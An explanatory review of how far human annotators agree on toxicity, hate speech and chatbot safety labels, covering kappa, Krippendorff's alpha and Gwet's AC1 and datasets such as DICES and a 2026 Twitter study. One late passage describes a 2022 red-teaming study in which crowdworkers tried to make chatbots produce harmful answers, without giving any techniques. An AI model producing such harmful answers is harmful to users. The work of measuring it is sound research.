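# Annotator agreement on toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety labels

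## What are annotators asked to judge, and how is their agreement measured?

Annotator agreement is the degree to which people who independently label the same material give it the same label. In research on harmful language, the material is usually a social media post or a chatbot conversation, and the label records whether it is toxic, offensive, hateful or unsafe. Developers use these labels to train content filters, to steer chatbots away from bad answers, and to test both kinds of system. Nobody can measure the harm in a sentence directly, so the labels rest on human judgment, which researchers check by asking several people and reporting how much they agreed.

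Papers usually report annotator agreement as a single coefficient with a maximum of 1. Its meaning depends on the formula and, to a surprising extent, on the share of items that were harmful.

### From items to labels

To make a harm dataset, researchers choose the items, have a few annotators label each one, and merge those labels into a single answer.

How researchers choose items determines how common harm is in the data. A random sample of posts is mostly harmless, so many researchers search for slurs or ask people to provoke a chatbot. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) analyses two large datasets. DICES-350 contains 350 conversations, selected from about 8,000, in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. Each of 104 raters judged every conversation on 16 aspects of safety, for a total of 582,400 judgments. The other dataset, D3, contains 4,554 social media posts,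 each judged by about 24 raters from a pool of 4,309 people in different parts of the world. Many projects cannot afford this many raters and use two or three per item.

Some projects instruct annotators to give their own view (descriptive annotation), while others instruct them to apply a written rule (prescriptive annotation). Most researchers then merge each item's labels by majority vote, which produces a single label but discards the minority's view.

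### Four kinds of label

The best-known definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online comments. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude or disrespectful and likely to make people leave a discussion. Under this definition, "Only an idiot would write this, go away" is toxic whoever the target is.

Offensiveness depends on whether a reader would take offence. A crude joke about a recent plane crash may offend many people without insulting anyone in the thread.

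Hate speech is abuse aimed at people because of a group they belong to, such as a post that calls immigrants vermin. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026), a study of hateful images, told the annotators who screened its source material to count negative stereotypes, degrading treatment and depictions of inferiority as hateful, so an image could qualify without a slur or threat. A project that counted only slurs and threats would label that image differently.

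A safety label marks a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation as safe, unsafe or uncertain under a list of harms. The list normally includes hate, but also harms such as bad medical advice. For example, if a chatbot politely tells a user with chest pain to wait a week before seeing a doctor, the answer is not toxic or hateful, but it would be unsafe under most lists.

### Raw agreement and the correction for chance

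Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. With three or more annotators, researchers calculate the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item, then average over all items. If two out of three people call a post toxic and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees, so raw agreement on that post is 0.33.

Raw percent agreement is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies, for two reasons given in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008). Two annotators who label at random will agree half the time with two labels but only a third of the time with three, so having fewer labels inflates agreement. Chance agreement is also higher when one label dominates. If 95% of items are harmless and two annotators assign labels at random in that proportion, without reading the items, they will agree on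 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of them.

Kappa is the standard correction:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The fraction's numerator is the annotators' agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, and its denominator is the largest value that difference could take. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

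Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate expected agreement. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and uses each rater's own habits. If one rater calls a share *a* of the items harmful and the other a share *b*, expected agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Fleiss' kappa takes any number of raters and pools their labels. If *q* is the share of "harmful" among all labels, expected agreement is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². (Despite the name, Fleiss' kappa extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi, and not Cohen's. Artstein and Poesio blame this for a good deal of confusion in the literature.)

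Krippendorff's alpha comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in communication research, and works with disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For two raters and yes/no labels, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short form:

alpha = 1 − (*n* − 1) × *s* / (*h* × *f*)

Here *n* is the total number of labels (two per item), *s* is the number of items on which the raters split, and *h* and *f* are the numbers of "harmful" and "safe" labels. In Krippendorff's example, two observers judge ten items and agree on six. They use one label 14 times and the other 6 times, so alpha is 1 − 19 × 4 / (14 × 6) = 0.095, which is barely better than chance.

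Alpha works with missing ratings because it leaves out any label that is the only one for its item. It also works with ordered scales, but the researcher has to decide how much small disagreements should count. In an example from Krippendorff, four observers label 12 units with values from 1 to 5. For the same ratings, alpha is 0.743 if all mismatches count equally, 0.815 if the values are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. Without any change in the ratings, this choice could raise alpha by a tenth of a point in a study of five-point toxicity ratings.

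The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another coefficient, AC1, along with a version for ordered scales, AC2. He was responding to the fact that kappa can be low when raters agree on nearly everything. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures, rates AC1's sensitivity to uneven labels as low, against moderate for alpha and high for kappa. AC1 has the same form as kappa with a different expected agreement. For two labels:

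AC1 = (observed agreement − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *e* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Gwet assumes that raters guess on only some items, and he infers more guessing when the labels are more evenly mixed. When nearly all labels are the same, his estimate of chance agreement, *e*, is close to zero, so correcting for chance barely changes the agreement score.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical ratings, such as severity on a scale from 0 to 100. It is the variation between items divided by the total variation, which also includes differences between raters and noise. James explains that some variants give the reliability of one rater's score and others the reliability of the average of several raters' scores, and that the two can differ greatly. By the Spearman–Brown formula, ratings with a single-rater ICC of 0.30 have an ICC of 0.81 when ten raters' scores are averaged.

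### The same 90%, twice

Suppose two raters label 100 items and agree on 90 of them. Only the first rater calls five of the other 10 harmful, and only the second calls the remaining five harmful.

In the balanced version, both raters call 45 items harmful and both call 45 safe. Each has then said "harmful" 50 times.

- Cohen's kappa: expected agreement is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.
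- Alpha: there are 200 labels, 100 of each kind, so alpha is 1 − 199 × 10 / (100 × 100) = 0.80.
- AC1: *q* is 0.50 and *e* is 2 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50, so AC1 is also 0.80.

In the skewed version, both raters call only 3 items harmful and both call 87 safe. Each has said "harmful" 8 times.

- Cohen's kappa: expected agreement is 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8528, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) = 0.32.
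- Alpha: there are 16 "harmful" labels and 184 "safe" ones, so alpha is 1 − 199 × 10 / (16 × 184) = 0.32.
- AC1: *q* is 0.08 and *e* is 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.1472, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.1472) / (1 − 0.1472) = 0.88.

| | Balanced | Skewed |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 45 | 3 |
| Both say safe | 45 | 87 |
| Split | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.32 |
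| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The kappa of 0.32 reflects real disagreement about which items are harmful. In the balanced set, when one rater says "harmful", the other agrees 45 times out of 50. In the skewed set, the other agrees 3 times out of 8. AC1 is still high because the raters agree on most items, including the 87 easy ones. Kappa is low because they disagree on most of the items that either of them flags, and someone building a filter for rare abuse should probably care more about that disagreement.

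Cohen's kappa and alpha can also differ slightly. If all 10 splits are in the same direction, so that one rater flags 13 items and the other only 3, kappa rises to 0.34 while alpha does not change. Cohen's formula includes the difference in strictness in its estimate of chance agreement, whereas alpha pools the labels regardless of who gave them. Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that alpha is close to Scott's pi, although James describes it as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters with no missing labels. In practice, the difference rarely matters.

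### Two cases from 2026

*AnimalFarm* is a real example of a skewed set. Chu and colleagues asked AI image generators for hateful scenes with cats, foxes, pigs and other characters in place of people, and got 13,124 images. Five annotators shared the labelling, with two judging each image independently and a third settling any disagreement. The first two labels matched on 96.0% of images, but alpha was 0.562.

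The gap arises because the annotators labeled most of the images hateful. The first two annotators both said "hateful" for 12,239 images, both said "not hateful" for 364, and split on 521. With labels this skewed, chance alone would produce about 90.9% agreement. The annotators agreed on about 96.0% of the images, which is a little over half of the way from 90.9% to 100%. AC1 on the same counts would be about 0.96.

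The same calculation can also be done for separate parts of the dataset from the published figures, and the part with higher raw agreement has the lower alpha. On images that the generators made from a text description, annotators agreed 98.2% of the time, and alpha is about 0.06. On images made by editing an existing picture, in one step or over a conversation, they agreed 92.6% of the time, and alpha is about 0.61. The text-based set had almost no harmless images in it. At least one of the first two annotators called 146 of them "not hateful", and both did so for just 5. The set therefore hardly tested whether people can tell hateful images from harmless ones, so both its low alpha and its high agreement are poor evidence of whether they can. The annotators had also seen the original human version of each scene before they started, which presumably made the hateful reading easier to spot.

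*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) provides a more extreme example, using 6,675 requests for malicious code or hacking advice from eight existing sources. Five language models judged whether each request asked for working code or for knowledge. They were not judging harm, but kappa is calculated the same way. Fleiss' kappa was 0.767 over the whole collection. On four of the sources, where the majority label was "code" for more than 99% of requests, it fell to between −0.006 and −0.081, although raw agreement was between 0.850 and 0.989.

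The lowest of these kappas, −0.081, belongs to a source called RedCode. All five models agreed on 100 of its 160 requests, and exactly one model dissented on each of the other 60. Random dissent at that rate would sometimes have fallen twice on the same request, so agreement was slightly below chance. Another source, CySecBench, had slightly lower raw agreement (0.839) but a kappa of 0.664, because it had many requests of both kinds.

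When nearly all items get the same label, kappa can be low even though annotators almost always agree. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this problem, known as the kappa paradox, in 1990. Young and Moody conclude that kappa is uninformative on such sources and that raw agreement is the right summary. They seem right about kappa, but their conclusion about raw agreement is more doubtful, since five models that answered "code" to every item without reading it would have scored 1.0.

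### Where the thresholds come from

Papers usually judge a coefficient against a standard, such as whether it is "substantial" or above 0.80, and readers need to know where those standards come from.

The words for levels of kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They call a kappa below zero poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and above that almost perfect. They drew up these bands, which they called "clearly arbitrary", to discuss one example. In it, two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis, and chose the same category for 43% of the patients in Winnipeg and 48% in New Orleans. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics guide, gives a different version by Altman, in which a kappa of 0.15 is "poor" rather than "slight"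 and one of 0.70 is "good" rather than "substantial". The guide adds that what counts as good agreement depends on what the measurement is for.

The cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.80 come from Krippendorff. Researchers usually treat a coefficient above 0.80 as reliable and one between 0.667 and 0.80 as support for only tentative conclusions. The linguist Jean Carletta recommended these cut-offs for language research in 1996, when the field had no standard of its own. Artstein and Poesio point out that Krippendorff had offered the lower figure very cautiously, and that he later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

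The *AnimalFarm* alpha of 0.562 counts as "moderate" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale but is too low to use under Krippendorff's rule. Neither standard is based on a calculation of how much disagreement a given use can tolerate. Krippendorff had in mind researchers who draw conclusions from the labels themselves. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) questioned whether the 0.80 threshold suits people who train models on the labels. In their simulations, as Artstein and Poesio summarise them, agreement coefficients were poor predictors of how well a model learns.

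### Before comparing two coefficients

The share of harmful items in a dataset matters most for interpreting agreement scores, and papers often leave it out. Suppose two annotators each catch 90% of harmful items, wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of items whether 50% or 5% of the dataset is harmful, but kappa will be 0.64 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. AC1 does not solve the problem, since it rises from 0.64 to 0.76 as the harmful share falls. A lower kappa for hate speech in ordinary posts than in a hand-picked set may therefore not show which task is harder.

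The reader also needs to know which coefficient was used, how many raters there were and, for an ICC, whether the figure describes one rater or an average. On an ordered scale, how the coefficient treats near misses can matter as much as it did in Krippendorff's example. It also helps to know whether the annotators worked alone, because some projects let them discuss hard cases before settling on a label, and Artstein and Poesio regard the resulting data as useless for measuring agreement. Even when annotators work independently, their agreement is limited evidence that a label is correct, because two people can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

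The uncertainty in an agreement coefficient also depends on sample size, and it is large when harms are rare. In the skewed example above, kappa was 0.32, and the raters agreed on only three harmful items. If both had called one of those three safe, kappa would have been 0.23. If both had instead called one more of the safe items harmful, it would have been 0.39. James urges researchers to report a confidence interval with every coefficient, and cites a survey by Klie and colleagues of 591 language datasets, which found that many papers report kappa without taking label imbalance or sample size into account.

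## How far do people agree about toxicity and hate speech in online posts?

People agree moderately about toxicity and hate speech in online posts. Most agreement coefficients reported since 2016 fall between 0.4 and 0.65, and few reach 0.667, the lower of Krippendorff's two cut-offs. Coefficients range from about 0.2 for German laypeople judging tweets or news comments to above 0.7 for some small groups of specialists. Much of this variation seems to come from how researchers chose the posts and the raters.

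### German tweets about refugees

*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) is an early and much-cited study from the European refugee crisis. To get training data for a German hate speech detector, Ross and colleagues gathered 13,766 tweets from February and March 2016 by searching for hashtags that people can use as insults, such as #Rapefugees and #RefugeesNotWelcome. They removed retweets, replies, near-duplicates, tweets with links or images, and anything hard to understand, which left 541.

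Six annotators from the research team labelled these tweets as hate speech or not, with two people judging each tweet. They knew the published definitions, but alpha was only 0.38, partly because the definitions leave much to interpretation. The researchers give the example "the refugees will live off our money", which is a sweeping and perhaps unfair claim, but not clearly hate speech.

They then ran a survey with 56 internet users, who each judged 20 tweets. A random 25 of them saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. All of them said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for both groups on all three questions, and showing the definition did not consistently raise it.

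The definition did change what people wanted to ban. Participants who saw it would have banned 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% in the other group, and they answered the "hate speech" and "ban" questions differently in only 18 of 500 cases. They had apparently aligned their own opinions with the definition, but they didn't agree any more about which tweets it covered.

Although individuals agreed little, the two groups ranked the tweets in nearly the same order. The share of people who called a tweet hate speech in one group correlated at 0.895 with the share in the other. This is roughly what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts: if one person's judgment has a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29, the averages of 25 and 31 people should correlate at about 0.86 to 0.92. Ross and colleagues suggest that researchers might collect many labels per tweet and predict a degree of hatefulness instead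 of a yes or no. Twenty tweets is a small sample, so the alphas are imprecise, but all six were low.

### Wikipedia comments and Jigsaw's fractions

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, collected labels on a much larger scale. They asked crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained "a personal attack or harassment". At least ten people labelled each of 115,737 comments, and alpha was 0.45.

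The researchers took several steps that probably raised agreement. They tried different wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one with the highest agreement. Crowdworkers had to pass a ten-question test, and the researchers removed anyone whose accuracy on test questions fell below 70%, which excluded about 2% of workers.

The comments also came from two very different samples. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, a majority of raters saw an attack in only 0.9%. The other 78,126 comments were written by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, around the time of the block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks, making the share for the whole set 11.7%. If the share of "attack" votes was close to that, an alpha of 0.45 means that two raters agreed on about 89% of comments, compared with 79% expected by chance.

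Two of the three researchers worked at Jigsaw, which used a similar method for Civil Comments, one of the best-known toxicity datasets. The comments come from a comment-hosting company of the same name that closed in 2017 and released its archive. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a large test set of online comments in which crowdworkers also recorded the identities each comment mentioned.

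*A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that Jigsaw asked about ten annotators to rate each comment's toxicity, and collected more than 100 ratings for some comments. A comment's score is the fraction of annotators who rated it toxic. Jigsaw scored narrower labels, such as threats, insults and identity attacks, the same way. Of almost 2 million comments, 8.0% count as toxic.

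The fraction of annotators who call a comment toxic preserves information that a majority vote would discard. If nine out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, its score is 0.9, and 36 of the 45 pairs of annotators agree (80%). If six do, the score is 0.6, and only 21 pairs agree (47%). A majority vote would label both comments "toxic". A score of 0.6 does not show whether the comment divides opinion or some annotators were careless.

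### One day on Twitter

The largest set of hate speech labels comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). They wanted to know how well Twitter enforced its own rules, so they needed ordinary tweets, not just those containing slurs.

The dataset contains 540,000 original tweets, drawn from a record of all 375 million public tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022. It has 45,000 tweets in each of eight languages, and another 45,000 from each of four countries where English dominates on Twitter (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Two-thirds of each sample was random, and the rest favoured tweets that had quickly attracted likes, replies and reposts.

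The team recruited 36 experienced annotators, all native or near-native speakers, and trained them to apply Twitter's own policy. A tweet was "hate" if it attacked a protected group or promoted violence against one, "offensive" if it was abusive or profane without such a target, and otherwise "neutral". Each sample had its own three annotators, who judged every tweet in it independently. The team hid four known positives, such as hateful posts from older datasets, in every batch of 2,500 tweets, and an annotator who missed any of them had to redo the whole batch.

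Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 overall. Among the languages, it ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. It was 0.42 for the general English sample, but 0.64 for tweets from the United States and 0.63 for those from India. All the samples came from the same site on the same day, and the annotators followed the same policy. Changing the three annotators and the sample of tweets was therefore enough to change kappa by about 0.2.

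The kappa of 0.50 mostly measures whether annotators could tell offensive tweets from neutral ones. It is weak evidence about agreement on hate speech, because hate was rare. In the random samples, 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average, and the general English sample had 114 hateful tweets out of 45,000. Fleiss' kappa for three labels is a weighted average of the kappas for each label, and a label that makes up a share *q* of the total has a weight proportional to *q*(1 − *q*). If 5% of the labels were "offensive", for example, "hate" would have about 3% of the weight.

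It also describes the labels before anyone corrected them. The study's first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful, so the final "hate" labels depend partly on one person's reading of the policy.

### Other datasets since 2020

*RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* (Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the lowest levels of agreement, an alpha of 0.19. For each of 85,000 reader comments, five crowdworkers judged whether a German newspaper, the *Rheinische Post*, should publish it. The question was broad, since they could reject a comment for racism or threats but also for advertising or for complaining about the moderators.

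Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, merged several older datasets, including some machine-written text, and had six students relabel about 11,500 examples after three rounds of training. Alpha for toxicity was 0.56. They compare this with alphas from three well-known earlier datasets: 0.51 for Social Bias Frames, which covers offensive posts and what they imply; 0.46 for HateXplain, whose annotators also marked the words behind their decision; and 0.64 for ToxiGen, which consists of statements about minority groups that the language model GPT-3 wrote.

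For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) showed annotators Reddit comments with the preceding conversation and asked whether each comment might be toxic, polarising or otherwise negative towards a person or group. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) averaged 0.42 across six languages.

For *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) recruited volunteers from organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety. The volunteers answered "yes", "unsure" or "no" to whether a tweet contained hate speech. Alpha was 0.54 for English, 0.65 for Greek and 0.74 for French. Their calculation places "unsure" halfway between the other answers, so a disagreement between "yes" and "unsure" counts a quarter as much as one between "yes" and "no". On 29% of the English tweets and 10% of the French ones, at least one volunteer answered "yes" and another answered "no".

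*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the refugee study. Crowdworkers judged whether comments from the TikTok accounts of six German parties referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether they portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant if both answers were yes. Alpha was 0.49 in a pilot with six raters per comment and 0.43 in the main phase with three.

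*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) reports a small check in which two annotators labeled 100 Reddit comments for personal attacks. They agreed on 96, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. These figures imply that each annotator labeled about seven comments as attacks, so the kappa depends on very few harmful comments.

The table lists these values in order of publication. A dash means the source does not report that detail alongside the figure.

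| Dataset | Year | Question asked | Raters per item | Share labelled harmful | Coefficient and value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wulczyn and colleagues, Wikipedia comments | 2016 | Personal attack or harassment? | 10 or more | 11.7% | Alpha 0.45 |
| Ross and colleagues, team's own labels | 2017 | Hate speech? | 2 | – | Alpha 0.38 |
| Ross and colleagues, survey | 2017 | Hate speech? Ban? How offensive? | 25 or 31 | 33% or 40% (hate speech) | Alpha 0.18–0.29 |
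| Social Bias Frames, cited by Atil and colleagues | 2020 | Offensive? | – | – | Alpha 0.51 |
| HateXplain, cited by Atil and colleagues | 2021 | Hate, offensive or neither? | – | – | Alpha 0.46 |
| Assenmacher and colleagues, news comments | 2021 | Fit to publish? | 5 | 5.3% | Alpha 0.19 |
| ToxiGen, cited by Atil and colleagues | 2022 | Toxic? | – | – | Alpha 0.64 |
| Reddit comments in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* | 2023 | Personal attack? | 2 | About 7% | Cohen's kappa 0.69 |
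| TRuST, from Atil and colleagues | 2025 | Toxic? | Pool of 6 | 47.9% | Alpha 0.56 |
| Tonneau and colleagues, Twitter | 2026 | Hate, offensive or neutral? | 3 | 0.29% hateful (random samples) | Fleiss' kappa 0.50 |
| ToxiREX, from Schouten and colleagues | 2026 | Possibly toxic? | 3 | 45% | Fleiss' kappa 0.42 (average; 0.32–0.60) |
| Liartis and colleagues, English | 2026 | Hate speech: yes, unsure or no? | 3 | 50% | Alpha 0.54 |
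| Liartis and colleagues, French | 2026 | Same | 3 | 54% | Alpha 0.74 |
| Liartis and colleagues, Greek | 2026 | Same | 3 | 38% | Alpha 0.65 |
| Hakimi and colleagues, TikTok pilot | 2026 | About immigrants, and negative? | 6 | 21.7% (both phases and qualification test) | Alpha 0.49 |
| Hakimi and colleagues, TikTok main phase | 2026 | Same | 3 | 21.7% (as above) | Alpha 0.43 |

### Why the values differ

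The choice of posts probably affects agreement most, because each selection method produces a different mix of easy and hard cases. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive language and found that 73 used keyword searches to select posts. Others collected posts from particular pages or users, and only a few sampled at random.

Suppose two raters judge 100 difficult posts. Each calls half of them harmful, and they disagree on 40. Raw agreement is 0.60 and chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is 0.20. If the set also includes 900 posts about football and the weather that neither rater flags, raw agreement rises to 0.96, chance agreement to 0.905 and kappa to 0.58, although the raters still disagree on the same 40 posts.

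Kappa can therefore rise as harmful posts become rarer, if the extra harmless posts are easy to label. It falls if raters flag some of those posts by mistake, as in the earlier example where they flagged 10% of harmless items.

Crowdworkers who rated German news comments seem to have often rejected different ones. Most of the 85,000 comments were a random sample of those the newspaper had published. Of the full set, 28,833 received at least one rejection, but only 11,193 received at least two. The paper describes the larger figure as comments that only one person rejected, but its counts add up only if it means at least one. By these counts, two raters agreed about 84% of the time, compared with about 80% expected by chance. The newspaper's own moderators had blocked only 211 of the 419 comments that all five crowdworkers rejected.

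Several other projects removed easy cases before annotation. Ross and colleagues searched for hostile hashtags on a single topic. Schouten and colleagues used a language model to pick out the roughly 10% of conversations that looked toxic, and Hakimi and colleagues used one to keep only comments about immigration. In the TikTok data, pairs of raters agreed on 56% to 69% of comments in the most contested topic clusters and more than 90% in clear-cut ones. A different mix of topics would therefore have given a different alpha.

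The number of answer options probably affects agreement less than what the labels mean. Extra labels create more ways to disagree, but they also make chance agreement less likely. In the refugee survey, the same people judged the same tweets with two yes/no questions and a six-point scale, and alpha was low for all three.

Definitions differ widely between projects. Liartis and colleagues took their tweets from existing datasets, so they could compare their new majority labels with the old ones. The labels matched on 72% of the Greek tweets, 66% of the English and 57% of the French. About half of the French tweets were hateful, so guessing would have matched almost as many. Yet the French annotators had the highest alpha of the three groups, which suggests that people working under one definition can agree well with each other and still disagree with an earlier team about the same posts.

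Small groups of trained or specialist raters tend to agree more than crowdworkers do. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), a review of hate speech datasets, lists Cohen's kappas of 0.78, 0.68 and 0.73 for German data in which two experts labelled offensive statements. But these groups also judged different posts, so the difference may not be due to training. In ToxiREX, the experts who labelled the English and Dutch comments had kappas of 0.35 and 0.32, no higher than those of most of the student groups who labelled the other languages.

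Language alone doesn't explain much either. Turkish had the highest agreement in both ToxiREX and the Twitter study, but Spanish had the lowest kappa on Twitter (0.36) and the second highest in ToxiREX (0.53), while German had 0.62 on Twitter and 0.32 in ToxiREX.

Some researchers also leave out the hardest cases after labelling. Wang and colleagues found nine datasets whose creators discarded items on which annotators disagreed, which would raise any agreement coefficient calculated from the rest. In Assenmacher and colleagues' dataset, keeping only the rejections on which all five crowdworkers agreed would make agreement perfect but leave just 419 rejected comments.

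### Has agreement risen since 2016?

There is no good evidence that agreement has increased over time. Some of the recent values in the table are higher than those from 2016 and 2017, but the newer studies used different posts, definitions and raters. Within the Twitter study alone, agreement varies by almost 0.3 between languages, which is larger than most of the differences between years.

The two German studies about immigration allow a closer comparison, but even they cannot establish a trend. Ross and colleagues found an alpha of 0.38 among researchers, and a decade later Hakimi and colleagues found 0.43 in their main phase. Hakimi and colleagues had split their question in two because agreement in an initial pilot was so poor. The pilot used one broad question and had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175, about the same as the lowest alpha in the 2016 survey. The platform and the comments also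 differed between the two studies.

To measure change over time, researchers would have to give old posts to new raters with the original question and instructions. TRuST comes fairly close, because its annotators relabelled material from HateXplain and ToxiGen. Their alpha of 0.56 lies between the 0.46 and 0.64 reported for those two datasets. But Atil and colleagues also included posts from other sources and wrote a new definition of toxicity, so the difference could come from the material or the instructions. Even an exact repeat would have a problem, because slang and political references that were obvious to raters in 2016 may mean little to raters now.

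## How far do people agree on whether a chatbot exchange is safe?

People agree on whether a chatbot exchange is safe about as much as they agree on whether a post is toxic, but the figures vary more. Kappa is usually between 0.5 and 0.7 when two or three annotators judge prompts or answers, but alpha was only about 0.15 to 0.22 when 104 Americans judged the same 350 conversations. The gap has more to do with what the researchers asked, how obvious the answers were and who did the rating than with chatbots themselves.

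### DICES and the one-"yes" rule

In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), raters read conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave, then judged the chatbot's last reply. Each conversation has far more raters than the three to five that most safety datasets use.

The larger of the two DICES datasets, DICES-990, has 990 conversations and 173 raters in the United States and India. Each rater saw only some of the conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings on 24 criteria. For DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, which left 104. About half of the 350 conversations already had an "unsafe" label from an expert or an earlier crowd, so harm is much more common in this dataset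 than in everyday chatbot use.

After checking that a conversation was legible, the DICES-350 raters answered 16 questions in five families:

- **Harmful content** (eight questions): could the conversation directly help someone cause serious and immediate harm to people or animals?
- **Unfair bias** (four): does it incite hatred against a person or group?
- **Misinformation** (one): does it contain theories that are demonstrably false or outdated?
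- **Political affiliation** (one): does it take up or play down a controversial topic?
- **Policy violations** (two): does it raise polarising topics, or promote brands, celebrities or products?

Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation with "yes", "no" or "unsure". A rater's overall rating was "unsafe" if any answer was "yes", "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" if every answer was "no". This rule ignores severity, so a chatbot that recommends a brand of running shoes can get the same "unsafe" rating as one that explains how to poison a dog.

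The rule can turn small inconsistencies into large ones. Suppose two raters answer "yes" to each question 2.5% of the time, at random. They will agree on any single question about 95% of the time. But each has 16 chances to say "yes" and will therefore call about a third of the conversations unsafe (1 − 0.975¹⁶ = 0.33), so their overall ratings will match only 56% of the time. Real raters do not answer at random, but a stray "yes" has the same effect on their overall rating. The rule can also hide disagreement. If one rater objects to a reply as biased and another as political, the dataset records that they agree.

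Of the 36,400 overall ratings in DICES-350, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated alpha separately for groups of raters and found values of 0.17 to 0.19 in the three age groups, 0.16 among women, 0.19 among men, and 0.15 to 0.22 in the five racial and ethnic groups. Raters from different groups agreed about as well as raters from the same group, so alpha for the whole pool should be about 0.17. At that alpha and with these label shares, two raters would give the same overall rating to about 57% of conversations, compared with 48% expected by chance.

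Prabhakaran and colleagues warn that alpha may overcorrect here, because there were about two "safe" ratings for every "unsafe" one and because researchers normally use alpha for small groups of raters. A large pool produces far more pairs that can disagree. They also report a simpler measure, the share of raters who chose their group's most common label, which averaged between 0.66 and 0.74.

The warning is fair but probably doesn't change much. A two-to-one ratio is a mild imbalance compared with the datasets in which kappa falls sharply. Alpha is based on an average over pairs, so adding more raters of the same kind should not lower it. If everyone had ignored the conversations and answered at random in the observed proportions, about 61% would still have chosen "safe", which is not far below 0.66.

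Agreement is also low in the large and varied pool that rated social media posts for D3, where the same analysis gives alphas between 0.09 and 0.14 in every age group and region.

### Red-teaming transcripts from 2022

An earlier measurement comes from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make chatbots behave badly, a practice known as red teaming. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts and scored the success of each from 0 to 4. The researchers chose to let the crowdworkers decide what counted as "harmful".

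They then drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts and had three other people score each one on the same scale. Fleiss' kappa for the four raters (the attacker and the three reviewers) was 0.32. When the researchers reduced the scores to two classes, counting 3 and 4 as success and anything lower as failure, kappa rose to 0.49. Without the attacker's score, it was 0.55.

Part of the rise from 0.32 to 0.49 comes from the formula, since Fleiss' kappa treats two different scores as a full disagreement even when they are close. Merging the scores removes the disagreement between a 3 and a 4, but a 2 against a 3 still counts. The attackers may have differed from the reviewers because they judged each answer against what they had been trying to get the chatbot to say.

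Some transcripts also required knowledge that the raters may not have had. Ganguli and colleagues note that it is hard to judge how harmful bomb-making instructions are without knowing whether they would work. They describe the overall result as "poor to fair agreement", a harsher rating than it would get on Landis and Koch's scale, where 0.49 and 0.55 are both moderate.

### Prompts, answers and refusals

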